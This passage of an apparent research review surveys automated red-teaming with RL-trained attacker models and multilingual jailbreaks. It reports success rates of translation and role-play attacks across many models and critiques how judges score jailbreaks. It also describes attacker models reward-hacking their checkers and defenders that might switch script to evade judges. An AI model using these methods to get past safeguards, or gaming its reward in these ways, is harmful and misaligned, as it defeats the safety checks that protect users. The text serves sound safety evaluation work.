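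In smaller, controlled runs, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose when it found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist it. Later versions of the attacker generally did better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, which suggests that the attacker was accumulating skill rather than losing old strategies as it learned new ones.

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 with human red-teamers on scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025. They removed the human-written attack from each scenario, asked the models to write a new one, and used GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had a single attempt and no access to the defender. It did significantly better when it could test its drafts, and GPT-Red did best of all. Since GPT-5.5 beat the humans without any attack training, RL explains only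 part of GPT-Red's margin over them. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, because people may find kinds of attack that it misses.

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its own models harder to attack, and used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red then attacked GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks in which the inserted text imitates the model's own reasoning, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. It also resisted all the human attacks recorded in the competition, although, for the reasons Nasr and colleagues gave, a fixed set of old attacks is a weak test.

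These are OpenAI's own measurements, and GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways besides this training. OpenAI had used earlier versions of the attacker since GPT-5.2, so no recent model without such training is available as a control. GPT-Red also produced many of the attacks used in both training and testing. Wallace and colleagues partly addressed this by keeping some tasks, and the strongest attacks, out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these held-out tests, depending on the set. The best evidence that self-play itself helps comes from the smaller runs, where defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against a fixed one.

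It is also unclear how much of this applies to jailbreaks, because GPT-Red's training emphasised prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues use that term for planted text and for user messages that override the developer's instructions. For example, if the detective publisher had written its rule into the chatbot's instructions and a reader persuaded the chatbot to break it, Wallace and colleagues would call that a direct prompt injection. They also trained GPT-Red on jailbreaks of the kind discussed here, rewarding it according to how close the defender's answer came to the most harmful one possible. But they say that GPT-Red has had less training on these, and every result above concerns prompt injection.

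Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft provide more direct evidence on jailbreaks, though at a much smaller scale. Their method, AdvGRPO, first trains an attacker alone and then alternates between training the attacker and the defender. The defender also earns rewards for helpful answers to harmless questions, since it could otherwise score well by refusing everything. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave harmful replies to 18.8% of HarmBench requests. This rate fell to 8.1% after training against a 7-billion-parameter attacker and to 4.7% after training against a 14-billion-parameter one. The model's general knowledge barely changed, but the defender trained against the larger attacker answered only 88.8% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 99.2% before training.

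When the attacker had no head start, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding new ones. The attacks nearly always failed, so the defender learned little from them and ended up less safe.

### How much the training adds

A high success rate for an RL-trained attacker does not show that the training caused it. The same model might do nearly as well with good instructions, as GPT-5.5 did against the human red-teamers. Three projects compared their attackers before and after RL, and the gains ranged from very large to negligible.

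In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) set out to build an attacker that could pursue any goal stated in plain words. They trained Qwen3-8B on 15 goals, mostly eliciting insults, slurs and other offensive text, then tested it on different goals, such as eliciting malware. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained several attackers against GPT-4.1 and compared each with the model it was trained from, using the same instructions for both. Chen and colleagues worked on a smaller scale, training under 1% of the parameters of an attacker that changes only a few words of a request.

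| Study | Attacker and test | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padmakumar and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, goals seen in training | 33.9% | 85% |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, new goals | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, several turns, HarmBench | 60.0% | 91.0% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, one turn, HarmBench | 0.5% | 71.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Word edits, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.5% | 58.0% |
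| Chen and colleagues | Word edits, GPT-5.4-mini | 15.6% | 16.0% |

The figures for Chen and colleagues are the share of replies that OpenAI's moderation tool classed as unsafe. Rows from different studies are not comparable.

The NVIDIA attacker gained about 51 percentage points on familiar goals and fewer than 9 on new ones. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because Padmakumar and colleagues used a language model to judge familiar goals and simpler pattern-matching programs to judge new ones. For some new goals, the description given to the attacker no longer matched what the program checked, and both attackers scored zero. Padmakumar and colleagues also chose this version of the attacker for its results on familiar goals, and another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on new ones. Still, success on some new goals peaked early in training while success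 on familiar goals kept rising, which suggests the attacker was partly specialising.

The largest gain in the table, for Qwen3.5-9B, combines two effects that the total doesn't separate. Before RL, the model had its own safety training and mostly refused to write attacks, so RL had to overcome that refusal before it could teach any tactics. Bullwinkel and colleagues have evidence that willingness alone doesn't make a model good at attacking. A version of Qwen2.5-14B with its safety training removed succeeded on 55% of HarmBench requests over several turns, slightly less than the 60% the ordinary version achieved with instructions alone. The ordinary version's rise to 91% after RL is therefore better evidence that RL teaches something about attacking. After RL, it also succeeded on 82% to 88.5% of requests against three target models it had not trained against.

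The trained attacker of Chen and colleagues beat the untrained one in all six combinations of target and judge, but in five of them the gap was only 0.4 to 5.1 points. The standard errors on the trained attacker's results in those five were 2.6 to 3.8 points, so most of the gaps could be noise. Only the GPT-3.5 Turbo result in the table, a gain of 19.5 points, is clearly larger. One likely reason for the small gains is that Chen and colleagues did not train the attacker against its real targets. To save money, they trained it to lower a guard model's confidence in the correct label for a prompt, and hoped that the same edits would also get past a chat model's refusal training.

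RL can therefore help a great deal when it trains a whole language model on replies from a real target, but it helps much less when training conditions differ from test conditions. A new language is another such difference, and none of these three comparisons measures its effect. Padmakumar and colleagues say they did not train or test for languages other than English.

### Collapse and faulty rewards

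The objective *J* depends only on reward, so a policy that uses one successful style every time scores as well as a policy that uses a hundred. Training tends to push the attacker towards a single style, because a style that works early is used more often, which leaves fewer chances to discover that others work too. In the detective example, the attacker might end up claiming to have finished the book in every message.

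Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attackers settled on a few ways of framing a request. They tried two remedies that keep the attacker's choice of words more random. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other kept the wording varied but did not change the dominant strategy. Because a model can express the same idea in many different words, they suggest rewarding new strategies directly.

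Padmakumar and colleagues tried a related reward, for attacks whose meaning differed from a set of reference attacks. It increased both variety and success on new goals with one combination of settings, but training failed completely with another. Wallace and colleagues had more success using many defenders with different strengths. Their attacker learned to probe each one for its particular weakness, whereas with a single defender it often settled on a narrow class of attacks.

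When an attacker collapses to one style, a model trained against it may remain weak against others. This may be why AdvGRPO's defenders improved less on a collection of older, hand-written jailbreaks, where the success rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Collapse also makes a failed attack less informative to a tester.

The other common problem is reward hacking, in which the attacker earns the reward without doing what its designers wanted. In early experiments, Padmakumar and colleagues rewarded an attacker for eliciting malware, but the program that assigned the reward only checked whether the reply contained code. The attacker learned to make vague requests for a script, and the target's ordinary code counted as a success. They saw much less reward hacking after they switched to a range of goals and used a language model with a detailed list of questions as the judge.

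Other projects add checks on the attack prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no reward for a prompt that appears to answer the harmful request itself, a common failure in longer conversations. Wallace and colleagues reject any attack that already contains the forbidden material and only asks for a change of form, such as a translation, because the target's answer would give the attacker nothing new.

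Some of these shortcuts involve switching languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues cancel the defender's reward if it answers an English request mostly in a non-Latin script, because doing so could let it evade the judge. Wallace and colleagues report a case in which the developer's instructions banned emojis and symbols, and an attacker asked for the reply in Chinese. The checking program wrongly counted the Chinese text as a violation.

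## The effect of language alone

The simplest way to attack a model in another language is to translate the harmful request and send it without a wrapper. The success rate of these plain requests is the baseline for calculating a wrapper's lift in each language.

### Early results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In 2023, Deng and colleagues first ran a small trial in which they used Google Translate to put 15 harmful prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 into 30 languages, then sent them to GPT-3.5. On average, about 11% of replies were unsafe in the ten high-resource languages, compared with 55% in the ten low-resource ones. But OpenAI had designed those 15 prompts to get past safety training. The rates were much lower on the 315 requests in MultiJail, which native speakers had translated.

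| Plain MultiJail requests | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Three high-resource languages, average | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Three medium-resource languages, average | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Three low-resource languages, average | 14.9% | 10.2% |
| Success in any of the nine languages | 44.8% | 27.3% |

On average, unsafe replies are more common in languages with fewer resources, but individual languages don't follow this order closely. GPT-3.5 gave unsafe replies to 28% of requests in Bengali and 8% in Swahili, both low-resource languages, and to 18% in Thai, a medium-resource language.

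The last row of the table describes an attacker who tries all nine languages and needs only one of them to work. The best-known figure in this area comes from the same kind of pooling. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated the 520 AdvBench requests into 12 languages with Google Translate and labelled GPT-4's replies by hand. They reported a 79% success rate for low-resource languages, counting a request as successful if it worked in at least one of four languages. The individual rates were 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani, an average of 35%. The rate in English, with one attempt per request, was below 1%.

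Pooling is a reasonable way to model a persistent attacker, and the gap remains when high-resource languages are pooled in the same way, since four of them together reached only 11%. If success in each language were independent, these rates would give a pooled rate of 84%, which is close to the observed 79%, so different requests often got through in different languages.

The two studies classify languages by resource level differently. Yong and colleagues class Bengali as medium-resource, for example, while Deng and colleagues class it as low-resource. Their success rates for Bengali on GPT-4 were similar, at 13.3% and 12.7%, although they used different requests. Much of the difference between their low-resource averages probably comes from the choice of languages.

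An attacker doesn't need to know the language. When Deng and colleagues replaced the native speakers' translations with machine translations, GPT-3.5's average unsafe rate in the nine languages rose slightly, from 10.2% to 11.2%.

They also put a popular English role-play wrapper around the translated requests. With it, GPT-3.5's unsafe rate was 72% in English and averaged 81% in the other nine languages. Plain requests had also succeeded more often in those languages, so the wrapper added about 71 percentage points in both cases. For GPT-4, it added 27 points in English and about 35 elsewhere. The link between a language's resource level and the unsafe rate nearly disappeared under the wrapper. When they translated the wrapper too, GPT-3.5's average fell to 59%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages, perhaps because the model no longer fully understood the instructions.

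OpenAI has long since replaced the models in both studies, so these figures are a record of the first generation of safety training.

### Harmful replies and irrelevant ones

A model that reads a language badly may refuse less often, but it may also fail to answer the question. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, measured the two effects separately. They translated AdvBench requests with an open translation model, and had GPT-4 sort its own replies into harmful, harmless (a refusal that recognised the request) and irrelevant. They then calculated

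$$\text{harmful rate}=\frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful}+\text{harmless}},\qquad \text{following rate}=1-\frac{\text{irrelevant}}{\text{all replies}}$$

In nine high-resource languages, GPT-4's harmful rate was 0% to 2% and its following rate was 98% to 100%. In the low-resource languages, the harmful rate was 25% to 38% and the following rate was 65% to 82%. So in the low-resource languages, GPT-4 refused less often and more often gave responses that didn't address the request.

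The first formula leaves irrelevant replies out of the denominator, which makes the low-resource languages look less safe than an ordinary success rate would. In Kamba, a Kenyan language, 28% of the relevant replies were harmful, but only 65% of replies were relevant, so about 18% of all requests got harmful replies. Counting every request lowers the average across the low-resource languages from 30% to about 22%.

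Yong and colleagues found the same pattern when they labeled GPT-4's replies. About two thirds of the replies in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, often because the model had identified the language or translated the request into English instead of answering. In other cases it misread a word, such as taking a computer "script" for the script of a play. The harmful answers in low-resource languages tended to be less detailed than those obtained with the English role-play wrapper.

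### Whether more safety training closes the gap

The obvious remedy is to do safety training in more languages. Shen and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. They translated a standard set of safety examples to cover five high-resource languages, including English, and five low-resource ones. They first fine-tuned the model on the good replies, then applied RLHF with a reward model trained on preferences in all ten languages. For comparison, they also tested Meta's chat version of the model.

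| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Following rate, high-resource | Following rate, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Multilingual fine-tuning, then RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

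(The paper gives the reductions for high-resource languages as 3 points larger than these rates imply, apparently because it subtracts from the low-resource starting rate.)

The model started out almost equally harmful in both groups, and each kind of training helped the high-resource languages more. Safety examples in a single high-resource language helped only in high-resource languages, while examples in a single low-resource language helped in neither group. Shen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is pre-training, which includes too little text in low-resource languages for later training to build on.

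That may be right, but the experiment is a limited test of it. The RLHF stage started from the fine-tuned model and made it more harmful in both groups, so the procedure worked poorly even where data was plentiful. The low-resource training examples also came from a translation model, whose errors could have made the training less effective. In most conditions, fewer than 40% of replies were relevant, so the harmful rates are based on a minority of replies.

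Some results from Deng and colleagues fit the pre-training explanation. They tested SeaLLM-v2, a model whose developers had further pre-trained and fine-tuned it in Southeast Asian languages. In Thai, it gave unsafe replies to 4.4% of MultiJail requests, compared with 18.1% for GPT-3.5 and 5.1% for GPT-4. It also did better than either model in Vietnamese and Javanese. In Swahili, which was not one of its target languages, 30% of its replies were unsafe and 64% were invalid. Training can evidently improve refusal in a particular language, at least when it includes learning the language, but the improvement doesn't automatically extend to other languages.

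### Translated requests to newer models

Marx and Dunaiski (2026) concluded in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* that translation alone no longer works well. They sent MultiJail requests in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Zulu and Xhosa to seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Only DeepSeek gave harmful replies to more than 10% of requests in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili.

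The low rates are believable, but the evidence for a decline is faulty. Marx and Dunaiski compare their results with an 83% harmful rate for GPT-3.5 in Swahili, taken from Deng and colleagues. That rate is for requests with the English role-play wrapper. The rate for plain Swahili requests was 7.9%, lower than the 13.0% Marx and Dunaiski found for DeepSeek.

Their test was also too small to rule out a modest effect of language. They translated each request, translated it back into English, and kept it only if it matched the original unusually well on three measures. Only 47 requests passed, so one reply changes a rate by about two percentage points. The difference between languages in the rate of harmful replies was not statistically significant (p = 0.089), but English had the lowest rate on every model.

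A test published the following month found large gaps on some newer models. For *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, an established English benchmark, into seven African languages and had people correct the translations. The table shows results for the directly translated requests with no attack added. Off-target replies are neither refusals nor harmful answers, and the averages exclude English.

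| Target model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Swahili | Harmful, Yoruba | Harmful, average of seven | Off-target, average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 9% | 20% | 15% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 0% | 8% | 3% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 11% | 58% | 32% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 5% | 8% | 8% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 1% | 7% | 4% | 8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 10% | 5% | 16% | 8% | 6% |
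| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 8% | 30% | 19% | 12% |

The gap has nearly closed for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.8 but remains wide for DeepSeek 3.2 and Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model. A model's behavior in Swahili, which has the most text of the seven languages, is a poor guide to its behavior in Yoruba. If Akinode and colleagues had tested only Swahili, the sole African language in many multilingual benchmarks, they would have missed most of the problem with Haiku.

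Akinode and colleagues emphasise that African languages mainly increase off-target replies. Averaged over their models, harmful replies rose from 15.8% in English to 17.2% in African languages, while off-target replies rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. But those averages also include two sets of requests with African settings, such as local institutions and exams, which models answered more often even in English. GPT-4o's harmful rate in English was 3% on the original requests and 23% on the version adapted to Africa. When the original requests were only translated, harmful replies increased more than off-target ones on GPT-4o, Haiku and DeepSeek.

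The Yoruba figures are quite uncertain because the judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with native speakers on only 61% of a sample of Yoruba replies, compared with 80% in Swahili.

Developers' own tests provide little evidence about languages like Yoruba. Anthropic ran its single-turn refusal tests for Claude Opus 4.1 in English only, according to the model's safety report, *Claude 4 1 System Card*. It later tested Claude Mythos Preview in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the results, reports an overall harmless rate of 97.84% on harmful requests, with minimal differences between languages. All seven languages are high- or medium-resource by the Common Crawl definition that Deng and colleagues use, so the results don't rule out a much larger gap in low-resource languages.

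### Translated conversations

Marx and Dunaiski also translated whole English conversations in which human testers had gradually led a model to a harmful answer. After the same filtering for translation quality, 55 conversations remained. The program sent the attacker's messages one after another, without adjusting them to the replies.

These scripts succeeded far more often than single requests, but translation made them less effective. The average success rate was 73% in English, 69% in Afrikaans, 62% in Swahili, 49% in Zulu and 46% in Xhosa. In English, the rates for individual models ranged from 53% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 84% for GPT-4o-mini. Claude was also the most resistant model in Afrikaans and Swahili, although the scripts succeeded against it slightly more often in Afrikaans (60%) than in English.

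Prompts in Zulu and Xhosa also got more nonsensical or unrelated replies. Marx and Dunaiski therefore blame poor translation, and report a correlation of about 0.9 between translation quality and success. But translation quality tends to be higher in languages the model itself knows better, so the correlation doesn't separate the two effects.

To test their explanation, they had native speakers correct the first message and continue the conversation themselves. Success rose by 12 points in Xhosa, 13 in Zulu and 20 in Afrikaans, but it also rose by 15 points in English, where there was nothing to translate. The speakers were free to respond to what the model wrote, which could explain much of the gain in every language. The gap with English grew slightly, from 27 to 30 points in Xhosa and from 24 to 26 in Zulu, when it should have narrowed if bad translation had been lowering success in those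 languages.

The human results are rough. The speakers worked with only three of the seven models and judged their own success, and their individual success rates in Zulu ranged from 29% to 79%. The only Swahili speaker gained just 1 point over the script.

### Separating the model, the language and the request

A high success rate in Javanese could mean that the model is less safe in Javanese. It could also mean that the requests are hard to refuse in any language, or that a few bad translations have changed the results. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these possibilities with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It estimates the ability of the people taking an exam and the difficulty of its questions at the same time. Here the models take the exam, and a safe reply counts as a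 correct answer. The probability that model *j* replies safely to request *i* in language *L* is

$$P(\text{safe})=\sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The first bracket is the model's ability, made up of its general robustness *θ* and an adjustment *δ* for its performance in that language. The second is the request's difficulty, made up of how hard it is to handle safely in English (*β*), the extra difficulty of the language as a whole (*γ*), and any extra difficulty that particular request has in that language (*τ*). *α* is how sharply the request distinguishes safer models from less safe ones, and *σ* converts the result into a probability, which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. If one question in Swahili gets past models far more often than expected from their general record in Swahili, the excess goes into *τ*.

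Zhang and colleagues fitted this to 1.9 million replies to MultiJail from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. They collected ten replies to every prompt because models often refuse a request on one try and answer it on another, especially in low-resource languages. A test with one reply per request will be less reliable in those languages, which are the ones people most want to know about.

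Twenty-two of the 61 model configurations failed most often in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of English requests and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Incomprehension explains little of this, since only 2.2% of Grok's replies showed a failure to understand the request. On a second benchmark, 22 configurations also failed most often in English, though not all were the same ones.

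The 22 configurations cover far fewer models, because most models appear several times with different randomness settings. The pattern may also depend on the languages and requests. In the African tests, Grok 4.3 was again slightly worse in English, but DeepSeek 3.2 gave no harmful replies to the English requests and many in Yoruba. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal, but it shows that English can't serve as the safe reference point for every model.

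The effect of language also varied by request. In Javanese, 44% of the requests compared were harder to handle safely than in English, even after allowing for the general difficulty of the language. The share was 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other languages. The largest gaps tended to be for requests about physical matters such as theft and weapons.

Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, but some of the most extreme values came from mistranslations, such as "warm a car" for "hot-wire a car". Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali checked 945 translations and found noticeable problems in 11%, including 40 that were poor or unintelligible. Of 30 extreme cases with perfect translations, they judged that 12 involved an idea foreign to the culture or a phrasing that had lost its threatening tone.

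The division between *γ* and *τ* depends on modelling choices. To fix the scale, the method needs some requests that are about equally difficult in every language, and Zhang and colleagues chose 40 using their own rule. Their list of the most affected requests also changes considerably when the reference language is not English. The estimates are more useful for finding suspicious translations than for explaining why a model failed.

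Part of the problem is in the original English requests. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 requests as benign or mostly harmless. Zhang and colleagues asked for these ratings after native speakers pointed out a question that seemed benign, about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card online. A model that refuses this question is scored as safe, even though there is nothing wrong with answering it helpfully. Deng and colleagues and Marx and Dunaiski drew on the same requests, so small differences between languages in their results may partly reflect how models treat harmless questions.

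## Scoring an attack in different languages

An attack's success rate depends on what the judge counts as a success, and this choice matters more when the model handles a language badly. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in Swahili. It refuses 40, gives irrelevant or incoherent replies to 35, and gives useful harmful answers to 25. The success rate is 60% if the judge counts every reply that isn't a refusal, but 25% if it counts only useful harmful answers.

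| Scoring rule | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase, using a list in Swahili | (35 + 25) / 100 | 60% |
| No refusal phrase, using a list in English | (40 + 35 + 25) / 100 | 100% |
| Harmful share of the relevant replies | 25 / (25 + 40) | 38% |
| Three labels: safe, unsafe, invalid | 25 unsafe / 100 | 25% |
| Graded rubric, if each useful answer earns 0.75 | (25 × 0.75) / 100 | 19% |

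Suppose the same attack in English gets 75 refusals, 25 useful harmful answers and nothing irrelevant. If the judge counts every non-refusal as a success, the attack succeeds 25% of the time in English and 60% in Swahili, but if it counts only useful harmful answers, the rate is 25% in both. A developer can use the 60% to see how often refusal failed in Swahili, but it is a poor measure of how much harmful help an attacker got.

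The result of scoring by similarity to a reference answer depends on the references. In the detective example, a reply that names the butler and one that names the doctor have similar meanings, though only one gives away the ending. The threshold can also turn a small change in similarity into a large change in the success rate. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues attacked the smallest Llama model using the graded reward, average similarity rose only from 0.58 to 0.63, but the success rate more than doubled as more replies passed the threshold. If comparing a Swahili reply with an English reference lowered similarity even slightly, the success rate could fall a lot. Their list of refusal words also includes "no", the ordinary Spanish word for "not", so the rule could count a harmful Spanish answer as a refusal.

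### Specific and convincing answers

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argued that jailbreak papers often exaggerate their results by treating any non-refusal as a success. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 harmful requests and a judge that grades how useful each reply is. The judge is a language model. It decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

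$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

An answer rated 4 on both counts scores 0.75, the value used in the table above. Irrelevant replies count as refusals, because a well-written answer to the wrong question could otherwise score highly. But the judge may not detect false details in a convincing answer.

To test the judge, Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 replies to 17 kinds of attack and took the median rating. They compared these ratings with the scores from several automated judges, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

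| Judge | Average overestimate | Average error, all replies | Average error, replies people scored above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 |
| PAIR's judge prompt | 0.152 | 0.205 | 0.224 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 |

Scoring attacks on GPT-3.5 by matching refusal phrases tended to rank them in the opposite order from human raters. Its rank correlation with the human ranking was −0.39, compared with 0.85 for the StrongREJECT rubric.

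Souly and colleagues also re-ran the example that Yong and colleagues used to illustrate their 43% success rate in Scots Gaelic. The original paper printed only the beginning of GPT-4's reply. Three new replies began similarly, but none contained useful information when translated into English. This is a good reason to distrust the example, but a single request can't show how far the 43% would fall under a stricter scoring rule.

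### Accuracy after a jailbreak

A model may give a poor answer because the attack has made it less capable. Souly and colleagues tested this by applying 37 attacks to Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained away its refusals. They also applied the attacks to harmless exam questions and gave these to GPT-4o. In both tests, the attacks that were best at preventing refusals tended to make the answers worse.

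Nikolić and colleagues measure this loss as the "jailbreak tax", and they tried to rule out other causes. They confirmed that Llama models made to refuse maths or biology questions still did well in other subjects. For the violently worded problems they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, they also wrote a harmless version about things like unicorns and magic potions. They kept only the problems that Claude could solve in the harmless version, so strange vocabulary alone would not explain a wrong answer.

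One of the eight attacks was translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili, chosen to represent high-, medium- and low-resource languages. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 44.5% of the hardest level of a set of competition problems. Translation reduced that accuracy by more than 40%, to below about 27%. That figure describes the translation attack as a whole, so it doesn't show whether accuracy fell more in Swahili than in Chinese. A maths problem has the same numerical answer in every language, which makes this method attractive where no reliable judge exists.

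The tax compares translated questions with the original English ones, so it includes translation errors and any weakness the model has at maths in the new language, as well as any damage from getting past the refusal. An attacker choosing a language would care about the combined loss. To isolate the damage from getting past the refusal, researchers would need to give the same translated questions to a version of the model that had never learned to refuse them.

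Later work confirms that a jailbreak tax exists but hasn't tested the result for translation. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models using harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement when comparing Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

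The two results may differ because the attacks differed. None of the 28 attacks used translation, but 19 hid the request in a cipher, and Zhu and colleagues found that models did much better on questions they could decode. If the same is true of foreign languages, a model that reads Swahili well should perform almost as well when attacked in Swahili. The 2025 figure would then be too high for current models, but nobody can tell from these experiments.

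### How reliable the judges are

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on replies from four open models under five types of attack. The researchers used StrongREJECT's automated judge to find replies that looked harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of them. By the researchers' counts, only 1,437 (22%) were harmful, though the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. The human standard for "harmful" was not especially strict, since instructions that wouldn't work could still count if the model was trying to comply.

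The researchers then tested four other judges on a set that was half harmful and half harmless, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better. Their accuracy also depended on the combination of attack and target. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

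These errors can change which attack looks strongest. Best-of-N makes many random variations of a request and keeps the reply that a judge scores as most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of any attack, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people had confirmed as harmful.

The same HarmBench classifier agreed closely with people in the test by Souly and colleagues. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of replies. Judging by the average errors they report, people gave about three quarters of the replies in that test a score of zero, and many of those would have been easy cases, such as plain refusals. The classifier's average error was 0.090 on all replies but 0.239 on those that people scored above zero. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only replies that another judge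 had already flagged, which left out the easy cases by design. Its accuracy figures therefore apply to difficult replies, and a judge would do better on everything a model writes. This design also can't measure how often the first judge missed real jailbreaks.

Even a judge with constant error rates can be accurate in one language and misleading in another. If *h* is the true share of harmful replies, *s* the share of them that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, the measured success rate is

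$$m = s\,h + f\,(1-h)$$

With the values for GPT-4 as a judge from the comparison by Chao and colleagues (*s* = 0.93 and *f* = 0.16), a true success rate of 50% would appear as 54.5%, which is close enough for most purposes, but a true rate of 5% would appear as about 20%. If the judge wrongly flagged 30% of harmless replies in Swahili, the 5% would appear as 33%. Researchers can correct the measured rate by solving the equation for *h*, but they need to know *s* and *f* for that language, and preferably for that attack.

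Those values will probably change. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models as judges on five tasks in 25 languages. It used Fleiss' kappa to measure whether each model gave the same verdict on the same content in different languages, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The average was about 0.3, and consistency was particularly poor in low-resource languages. Larger models and multilingual training did not reliably improve it. A review, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), describes a judge that had very low agreement with people in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. These findings are about language-model judges in general. TukaBench provides more direct evidence for harmful requests, because its judge agreed less with native speakers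 in Yoruba than in Swahili.

Using several judges only partly solves the problem. Fu and Liu found that combining models made verdicts more consistent across languages, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous on some kinds of request but still disagreed with the human labels.

### Grading replies in another language

A common alternative is to translate replies into English before grading them. Researchers can then use a judge that works well in English, but the translator may be weak in the same languages as the judge. Translation can turn correct instructions into nonsense, or make a muddled reply seem more useful than it was.

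Native speakers can catch these errors by grading a sample of the untranslated replies. The sample should include replies that the judge called harmless, since checking only the flagged ones would never reveal a missed jailbreak. To judge whether technical instructions would work, the graders also need some knowledge of the subject, or help from someone who has it.

Replies in the wrong language need a separate label. If a model answers a harmful Swahili question in English, the attacker still gets the help and can translate it, so the reply should count as a success when measuring harm, but not as evidence that the model will write harmful text in Swahili. A reply that only translates the question into English is neither a refusal nor a success. Researchers who discard wrong-language replies without reporting how many there were may hide the main difference between two languages.

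### Repeated attempts and small samples

Many tests count a request as broken if any of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The formula also applies to the judge's mistakes. If a model never gives harmful help but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its replies, the measured success rate after 50 attempts per request would be about 64%. The judge may make more of these mistakes in a language where the model produces more confusing text, so the comparison may be unfair even with an equal number of attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

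Choosing the best of several attacks has a similar effect. No attack that Souly and colleagues tested averaged more than 0.74 on any of three models, but picking the highest-scoring attack for each request raised the averages to between 0.95 and 0.99. Some of that increase is real, since different attacks work on different requests, but picking the highest score also favours replies the judge overrated.

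Small samples add uncertainty even with a perfect judge. Suppose an attack succeeds in 15 of 30 trials. The simplest 95% interval is

$$0.5\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{30}}$$

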